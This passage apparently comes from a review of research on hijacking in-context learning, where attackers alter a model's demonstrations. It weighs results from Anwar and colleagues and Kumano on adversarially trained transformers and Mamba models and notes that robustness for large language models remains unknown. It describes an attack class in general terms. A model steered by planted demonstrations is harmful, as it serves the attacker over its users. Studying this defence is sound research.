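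This argument does not apply to transformers with softmax attention and normalisation, and the 8-layer transformers of Anwar and colleagues did become harder to hijack. The claim that the full transformer architecture permits robustness to altered demonstrations therefore rests on simple regression experiments, not a proof. The Mamba and softmax models that learned to ignore marked demonstrations support the claim only for corruption similar to what they saw in training.

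Adversarial training also requires researchers to decide in advance which tasks and attacks to include. Anwar and colleagues drew every task from one known distribution, and Kumano's unseen tasks were new rotations of a familiar pattern. The demonstrations given to a language model may define a task nobody anticipated, and an unusual example may be an attack or the most useful one in the prompt. None of these studies trained a large language model against an attacker who could freely rewrite some of its demonstrations, so it is unknown whether suitable weights exist for that case or whether training would find them.
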